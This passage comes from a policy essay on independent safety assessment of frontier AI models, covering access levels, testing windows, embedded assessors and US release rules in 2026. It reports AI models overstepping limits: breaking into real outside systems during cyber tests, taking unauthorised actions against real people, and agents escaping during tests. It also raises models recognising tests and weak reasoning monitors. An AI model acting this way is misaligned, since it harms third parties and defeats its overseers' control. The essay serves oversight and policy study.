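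The other objection is that assessments take up staff time and put a developer's secrets at risk. METR's pilot took substantial work from staff at all four companies, and its investigation of the break-in made demands on OpenAI's staff during an unusually busy period. Assessors also have few people to spare. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research commits a team of six to a single developer for four months. Each outsider who learns how a developer trains its models might also leak that information. Apollo Research replies that an assessment during training need not delay a release, because it can run alongside the training. This answers the complaint about time but leaves the risk of leaks unaddressed.

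Assessment doesn't always need to be equally deep, however, because software can do the constant monitoring. OpenAI now requires AI monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outside assessors could then focus on checking that the monitors work and that staff act on the alerts. METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. At OpenAI, such a log might have alerted the staff who dealt with the July alert to the sighting in late May.

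## Choosing an independent assessor and giving it enough access

A developer tests its own model, decides what the results mean and earns money from the release. An independent assessor is an outside body that tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. Some assessors get only a few days with an unfinished version of the model. Embedded assessors have staff inside the company who can see some of what its researchers see.

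### The argument for independence

The case for an outside assessment before release has three premises:

- Nobody can undo some harms once a model is out.
- Tests of earlier models do not settle whether a new one is safe.
- Only the developer holds the decisive information, and it also gains from releasing the model.

If all three are true, someone has to examine the new model before its release, and the developer's word is not enough.

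Irreversible harm is easiest to show for open weights, because nobody can recall them. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but can't undo the help someone has already got from it in building a weapon. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore strongest for severe harms and weaker for common faults that the developer can quickly notice and correct.

Evidence from earlier models can be almost enough to assess a minor update, but it was of little use in predicting Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

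A gap in Anthropic's safety filters is an example of information that only a developer has. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Nobody testing the public service could have discovered it. Anthropic disclosed it in a report that also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Developers do publish bad news, but a conflict of interest can affect even an honest risk assessment, because much of the assessment is judgement and people who want to release a model may read doubtful evidence generously.

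The argument also depends on an outsider noticing or reporting something that the developer would not, though its supporters often leave this unstated. METR's reviews of Anthropic's work are among the best evidence on this point.

### What METR's reviews added

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July. The part on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic argued that these models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally. It also expected its safeguards to prevent many of the catastrophes that misalignment might otherwise cause. Anthropic had Claude review the assessment, but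 a developer's own model is not an independent assessor.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

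How long the conclusion holds depends on the reasons for it. Good safeguards or well-aligned goals might still protect people when the next model is more capable, but an argument from limited capability gets weaker with every improvement. A reader who accepts METR's reasons therefore has to reconsider the conclusion for each stronger model.

METR also worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in monitoring, one of the main safeguards. They still can't examine the examples, so they have to trust METR's description of how the examples affected its assessment.

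The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not whether it had reported the facts correctly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and after hearing its comments, METR made only minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

METR had found similar problems in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence,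 including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

For a later review of the same subject, METR had much greater access, including a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

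METR accepted Anthropic's final rating in all three reviews but found weaknesses in the supporting evidence. Those weaknesses matter to anyone deciding how much to rely on the rating or when to repeat the assessment.

### Objections to outside assessment

Developers know their models best, and almost no one else can run some of their experiments. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss towards misuse to estimate the worst the model could do, it asked outsiders to review the work instead of repeating it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. The reviewers' comments still improved the work by leading OpenAI to change its final training process, and OpenAI gave reasons for the suggestions it turned down.

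Insiders can also overlook their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. METR's request for records led Anthropic to look again, and staff came across the missing set in August while assembling the material. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

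Leaks are a more serious worry. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, which would also help an attacker. A malicious assessor could misuse a version with reduced safeguards. Even an honest assessor who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and rooms where assessors can read documents but not take them away. These precautions protect files better than know-how. To protect know-how, a developer can require a waiting period before an assessor works for a competitor, but this restricts a field that already has too few people.

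An assessment can also delay a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, so four weeks of outside testing would have taken 40% of the time between them. But assessors can do much of the work during training. More time may even help the developer, since assessors who can repeat and correct their tests are less likely to overstate a danger.

A shortage of expert assessors is harder to solve. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff to oversee a company of Anthropic's size. If every developer relies on the same few assessors, those assessors may miss the same problems at each one. Agreed standards would help a little, because assessors would spend less time negotiating terms. Checking a developer's methods also takes fewer people than repeating its experiments.

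Developers should check an assessor's security as well as its expertise, because outside testers can cause accidents too. All four incidents that Anthropic found took place in tests built by one outside partner, where a faulty set-up connected Claude to the internet. UK AISI had a separate incident when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

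The same incident also shows the value of a second opinion. Anthropic and UK AISI each investigated it, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If Anthropic had investigated alone, readers would have seen only one interpretation.

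Assessors also depend on the developer's goodwill. Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, and that an accountant with similar personal ties to a client would have to withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and METR admitted that such pressure affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. Publishing the terms of access lets readers see the problem, but removing it would require legal powers that no private assessor has.

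Finally, an assessment may reassure people more than it should, because a conclusion such as "METR agreed that the risk was low" is easy to repeat without the reasons or the doubts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught their models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can challenge it and develop better standards. This is a good reason to distrust a verdict given without evidence by any assessor, including METR, where Cotra works.

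Despite these objections, an outside assessment is worth having when the assessor has enough access to test the claim and enough freedom to report an unwelcome result.

### Levels of access

"External testing" can mean anything from a few days of querying the model to months of access to the developer's training records. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an assessor may receive: access to the model, information about it, and time.

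With black-box access, the assessor sends requests and reads the model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. This access may include versions of the model without refusals or filters. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the assessor study everything the model computes and train the model further.

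Log-probabilities can save testers work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a question with a particular forbidden word. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing the word, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. With log-probabilities, the tester can read the 1% directly. This is harder with longer answers, because a model can express the same harmful idea in many ways.

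A developer can give an assessor information such as the training data, its own test results, the product's settings and details of the safeguards. This helps the assessor find gaps in the developer's tests and check its claims. But the more the assessor knows, the more damage a leak could do.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They believe these correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European code, which doesn't define the standards in detail.

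| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

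The levels give developers and assessors common terms, but real arrangements don't always fit them. For its October review, METR had a detailed internal report but no access to a model. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it had black-box access with visible reasoning. It also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. It relied mainly on that information and on background knowledge, supplemented by its own tests. A label such as "AL1" or "AL2" wouldn't show how much of the conclusion depended on what Anthropic had told METR.

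The right level of access also depends on the claim being tested. Black-box tests can be enough to show that a filter fails, but an assessor investigating whether a model has hidden motives may need access to its internals.

### Testing windows and the 20-day standard

Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Assessors need this time to design tests for the particular model, find faults in those tests and rerun them.

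Developers have usually allowed less. The figures below come mainly from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and assessors' reports. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so those documents are the better source for exact figures. The last column counts weekdays, including the first and last day where the dates are known.

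| Model | Assessor | Testing window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 3–9 September | 5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 2–9 April | 6 |
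| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

None of these windows reached 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5, receiving its first checkpoint on 10 July, four weeks before the release, and sharing preliminary results on 1 August. The six-day window for o1-preview predates the code. The three-day window for Opus 4.6 came after the code's publication and was less than a sixth of the recommended time.

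The list includes only assessments whose length was disclosed, so it may not be typical. A short window also limits some tests more than others. An institute can run tests it has already prepared on a new model within days, but it will struggle to investigate anything unexpected in that time.

Apollo Research had that difficulty with Opus 4.6. It received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo needed new experiments and expected them to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. Declining was more useful to readers than a weak assessment, which they could have mistaken for approval.

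Twenty business days is a sensible default, though it would be generous for a minor update and may be too short for a model that recognises tests. A late warning of a bug, like the one METR received about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can also use up several of those days.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors avoid some of this hurry because they can start work before a model is ready for release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared this to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes place their own staff inside a bank. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

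Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work. It cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, though it can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

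OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with its own subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies their inner workings). Their agreements are narrower than the one at Anthropic, as the terms for Apollo Research and Transluce show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
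|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
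| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can ask for it to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for it to protect non-public information |
| Publication | No veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities within that run and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI also plan a separate test of the company's monitors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work, and it is closer to consultancy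 than to a public check.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but considers it well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about the gap, describing its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages matter because a warning may not reach the people who need it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. An assessor who can read only selected records of one training run could easily miss such a failure.

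Apollo Research has disclosed that its staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly may therefore say nothing. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

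Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These disclosures help readers judge how complete the work is, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious weakness in Transluce's terms. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal, and if Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI and will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. Outsiders would still have to trust the committee to act on the evidence.

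Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on access and publication, but it still depends on the company's consent. Redactions can also remove a great deal, as they did from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The terms at least let METR tell readers when its findings depend significantly on redacted material.

Both arrangements improve on earlier ones. Sample contract clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing, and made the output of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential. In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit METR's November summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

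### Funding and accreditation

A developer can also influence an assessor through payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor that relies on such work may still worry about getting the next contract, because the developer chooses whom to hire.

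Some assessors therefore refuse payment. METR worked unpaid on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI is paying for its computing, devices and workspace. Free computing is still a benefit to the assessor, even if testing would be impossible without it. An assessor that charges no fees also has to find money elsewhere, which limits how many models it can examine.

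A better arrangement would not let the company paying for an assessment choose the assessor. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could use it to appoint assessors. The assessor would have less reason to please the company under review. A fund would not increase the number of experts, and its managers would need protection from the same companies' influence.

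Anyone can call themselves an independent assessor, a problem that accreditation would address. An accrediting body could check competence, security and conflicts of interest before an assessor starts work, much as accountants must meet rules on independence before they audit a company. The AEF-1 standard offers a starting point. Transluce intends to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so that readers can compare them with a published minimum. Transluce would still be reporting on itself, because a standard alone doesn't ensure that anyone else checks.

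Strict rules could also do harm if introduced too early. A rule against all social ties might exclude many of the people who understand the newest models. And if Cotra is right that the methods are unsettled, an accrediting body might approve assessors for following a procedure that doesn't work. The body could safely begin with rules on conflicts of interest, security and disclosure, where other professions have long experience, and leave the choice of tests open.

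### A checklist for reading an assessor's report

These questions help a reader decide whether an assessor was independent and well informed enough to support its conclusion.

1. **What did the assessor examine?** Look for the exact version and the date. If it was an early checkpoint, the developer should explain what changed before release. If the assessor only read the developer's documents, it reviewed an argument and did not test a model.
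2. **Does the access match the claim?** A claim that a model lacks an ability needs tests with reduced safeguards and good elicitation. A claim about hidden motives needs at least the model's full reasoning, and perhaps its internals. A claim about monitoring needs records from the company.
3. **Which facts did the assessor check for itself?** Treat the developer's assurances as assumptions, and ask whether the conclusion would survive if one of them were false.
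4. **How many working days did it have?** For a substantially new model, fewer than 20 calls for an explanation. The assessor should identify the tests it had no time to run.
5. **Who chose the questions and the evidence?** A developer that selects the transcripts can leave out the worst ones, even by accident. Random samples, or records that the assessor picks, are better.
6. **Who could block, edit or redact the report?** The assessor should disclose whether anyone used that power and whether the missing material affected its conclusions. A right to edit is a concern even when the assessor approves the final text.
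7. **Who paid, and what ties exist?** Count free computing, hopes of future work and close personal relationships as well as fees.
8. **Could the method have produced bad news?** The assessor should have evidence that its tests can detect the problem, such as a positive control. It also helps if the assessor has published unwelcome findings before, or has declined to give a verdict when it lacked the evidence.
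9. **Does anyone claim more than the assessor did?** Compare the developer's announcement with the assessor's own words. An assessor that found one risk low, for one version and for limited reasons, has not approved the model's release.

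## Deciding about release on the evidence

The same assessment finding can justify different decisions about releasing a model, because the people who decide also weigh the benefits of release, the drawbacks of waiting and the chance that the assessors missed something. In the United States the developer usually decides, but the federal government gained influence during 2026 through an executive order, an unpublished testing framework and pressure on individual companies.

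### The choices

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The model is well below the danger thresholds, or its safeguards withstand serious attacks | Faults that appear only in wide use |
| Release to selected users | The model has a dangerous ability that defenders can also use | A selected user misuses the model or causes an accident |
| Stronger safeguards first | Tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, or attackers get past the present safeguards | Attackers find a new way through, or steal the weights |
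| Delay | Results are inconclusive and further tests could settle them | Staff may go on using the model in the meantime |
| Internal use only | The developer can monitor its own staff and agents but not the public | Theft, misuse by staff, or harm by the model itself |
| No further training | The developer could not secure or control a stronger model | Existing models stay in use, and competitors may continue |

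Developers have already made several of these choices. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after trying, and failing, to make it much more dangerous than models already available. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Anthropic kept its Model 2 in-house. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

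Keeping a model in-house protects the public only if the developer also secures and monitors it. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in that break-in.

A developer can expand a limited release or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't take back published weights. This favours starting with a restricted release when the evidence is doubtful. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Mythos 5.1, applying extra safeguards when its weapons tests were inconclusive.

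### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations instead of the public, out of concern about its ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own. Public trends had not predicted this ability. Such a model can help defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software, but it can also help attackers exploit them, so it matters who gets access first.

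By September Anthropic had made the restriction a regular arrangement, offering Mythos models to vetted organisations and more heavily filtered Fable models to the public.

The restricted release gave defenders a head start of only a few months. About four months after the announcement, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers found could also carry out complete attacks. How much the head start helped depends on how many weaknesses defenders repaired in that time.

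Choosing users carefully does not remove the risk of accidents. Even at UK AISI, which has long experience of testing, a later model called Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

The announcement also changed American policy. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security and mainly tried to override state safety laws. Less than two months after the announcement, the president signed an order on testing models for hacking ability.

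### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system with these parts:

- **A classified test.** The agencies develop secret benchmarks of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
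- **Early access.** Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- **A say in who comes next.** The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
- **No licensing.** Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

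The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. Any 30-day period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which would roughly meet the European code's 20-business-day standard. But developers are asked for at most 30 days, so a developer could offer only three.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that tended to work against its developer, would not qualify unless it was also strong at hacking. The order also ties access to the release date, although staff may have been using the model for months by then.

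The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out further gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. And if the government stores sensitive details of many models together, the collection becomes a target for hackers.

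### The August framework

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline and talks on the next steps had begun. The government did not publish the framework.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records and sued to obtain them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the group received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The pages confirmed that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing about the rules. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

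Developers can formally refuse to take part, but refusing may be hard in practice. By early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does not name the model or the legal power used. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has good reason to accept a voluntary test. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

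The White House has since extended its role beyond hacking tests. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to carry out an accord with six leading developers. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

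On 4 December Hashim and colleagues reported that the force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Executive Order 14409 contains no power to set this deadline, so the deadline presumably rests on the accord or on informal pressure. A developer without an auditor then had 27 days to find one, and few people are qualified to do the work. The deadline could also weaken the independence it is meant to secure, because a company in a hurry can choose the auditor that asks for the least access.

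### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, and none had become law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a notice from Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Hashim and colleagues compare the three.

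| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| At what stage | Before internal use and before release | Before release | The July text covers both development and deployment |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, who could also issue emergency orders | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |

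Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. It would also cover models that a developer keeps in-house, which neither a release licence nor the August framework is designed to do. It still might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during tests, and a rule about "internal deployment" would have applied only if the law counted those tests as deployment.

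The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The government could then slow or stop further training, a decision developers have so far made themselves.

The bills also differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval, so an inconclusive assessment could keep a model off the market. Where the government can only block a release, officials have to act to stop it, so an inconclusive assessment could leave the developer free to proceed. A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability doesn't show that the model lacks it, so the rule for unclear evidence may affect more releases than the choice of tests does.

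A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Its effect would depend largely on how officials had to prove the threat, because a test can show that a model builds working attacks but not how many people those attacks would hurt.

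All three bills in Congress depend on having people who can do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on one proposal for mandatory assessment, warns that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, though CAISI would need to grow first. In June, the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gave CAISI's appropriation as $15 million and proposed $100 million a year.

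Supporters of private verification think government rules would go out of date too quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argued for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition may improve their methods, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient if developers choose and pay them.

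Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Anthropic's last two major releases were ten weeks apart, and at that pace it would release seven more models before those measures took effect. The bill is also still a draft with one Republican sponsor. When the outline came out, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

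### State and European duties

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models. The laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law requires large developers to publish documents showing how they follow good safety practice and to report severe incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains. A developer must therefore disclose its safety plans, but it doesn't need the state's permission to release a model.

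Developers who sign the European code of practice agree to assess a new model's serious risks before release and to bring in outside testers, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes that American companies have signed.

Congress has been divided all year over whether federal law should replace the state laws. An early version of Trahan's bill, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that this clause made it harmful overall. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate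 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

### The dispute over mandatory assessment

Supporters of mandatory assessment argue that some harms cannot be undone and that a few companies should not decide alone how much danger everyone else has to accept. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Senate to require independent assessments before both internal use and release. It argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. The year's events support this argument, since OpenAI's assessors got narrower access than its chief executive had pledged.

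The most common objection is delay. A month's wait postpones the model's benefits, including its use in defending software. It could also reduce the United States' lead over China. A 30-day review would use up a fifth of a five-month lead only if the developer made no progress that month while its competitors advanced, but its staff can go on training the next model during the review.

A law that stops an American company from releasing a model can't stop a Chinese company from publishing comparable weights some months later. Opponents of blocking releases conclude that it leaves the danger in place and gives the market to a rival. Supporters can answer that a delay of a few months is worth having if defenders use the time, and that the most capable American models are the ones the world has no experience with. Both arguments depend on how far behind the Chinese models are, which varies by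 ability.

Small developers would find fixed costs harder to bear. A company of 20 people can't easily spare several of them to answer an assessor's questions. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. But spending indicates how large a developer is better than it indicates how dangerous its models are. Training methods improve quickly, so a small company might later be able to afford to build a model that only a large one can build now.

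Developers of open-weight models, large or small, face a greater burden. A hosted model can pass an assessment because its filters work, but an open-weight model can't rely on filters. A law that required the same level of safety from both might in effect ban the strongest open models. Some people would see that as the law's purpose, while others would see it as handing control of the technology to a few companies. Outside researchers would also lose the models they can study most closely.

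Officials could also abuse a power to block models. They could hold back a model because its developer had criticised the government, or quickly approve a political ally's model. Secret criteria make this hard to detect. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case over the August framework, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". This is a strong objection to the present arrangement, which relies on unpublished rules and informal pressure, but a weaker one to a law with published standards, written reasons and a right to appeal to a court. Some test questions would still have to stay secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test.

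### Which disagreements a test could settle

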